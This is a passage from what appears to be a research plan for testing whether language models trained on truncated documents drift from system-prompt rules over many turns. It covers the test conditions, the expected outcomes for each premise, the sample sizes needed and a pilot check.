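- **Turn:** keep the total length at 20,000 tokens but divide it into 1, 10 or 50 turns.
- **Conflict:** have the user contradict the system prompt early or late, and include legitimate changes to catch excessive persistence.

The tests should use rules that earlier replies don't reveal, such as the $50 limit on recommendations. To distinguish forgetting from disobedience, the researchers should also ask the model to state its rules in a separate copy of each conversation. In some conversations, they should insert two earlier replies that break the rule. Under the bit process, models trained on cut documents should recover less often from these lapses, even if they do equally well when the earlier replies follow the rule.

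If the base models use their openings equally well, premise 2 fails, at least at this size. If they differ before fine-tuning but not after, premise 3 fails. If a difference remains after fine-tuning but accounts for only two points of a 30-point decline, premise 4 fails, because something else causes most of the drift.

The researchers would need about 1,000 conversations per model to detect a five-point difference when compliance is around 80%. Running these would take little compute compared with pretraining, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty from having only three runs per combination. Models with 1.6 billion parameters may also follow system prompts too poorly at turn 1 to show a clear decline. The researchers could check this with a pilot on one fine-tuned model before training all twelve.
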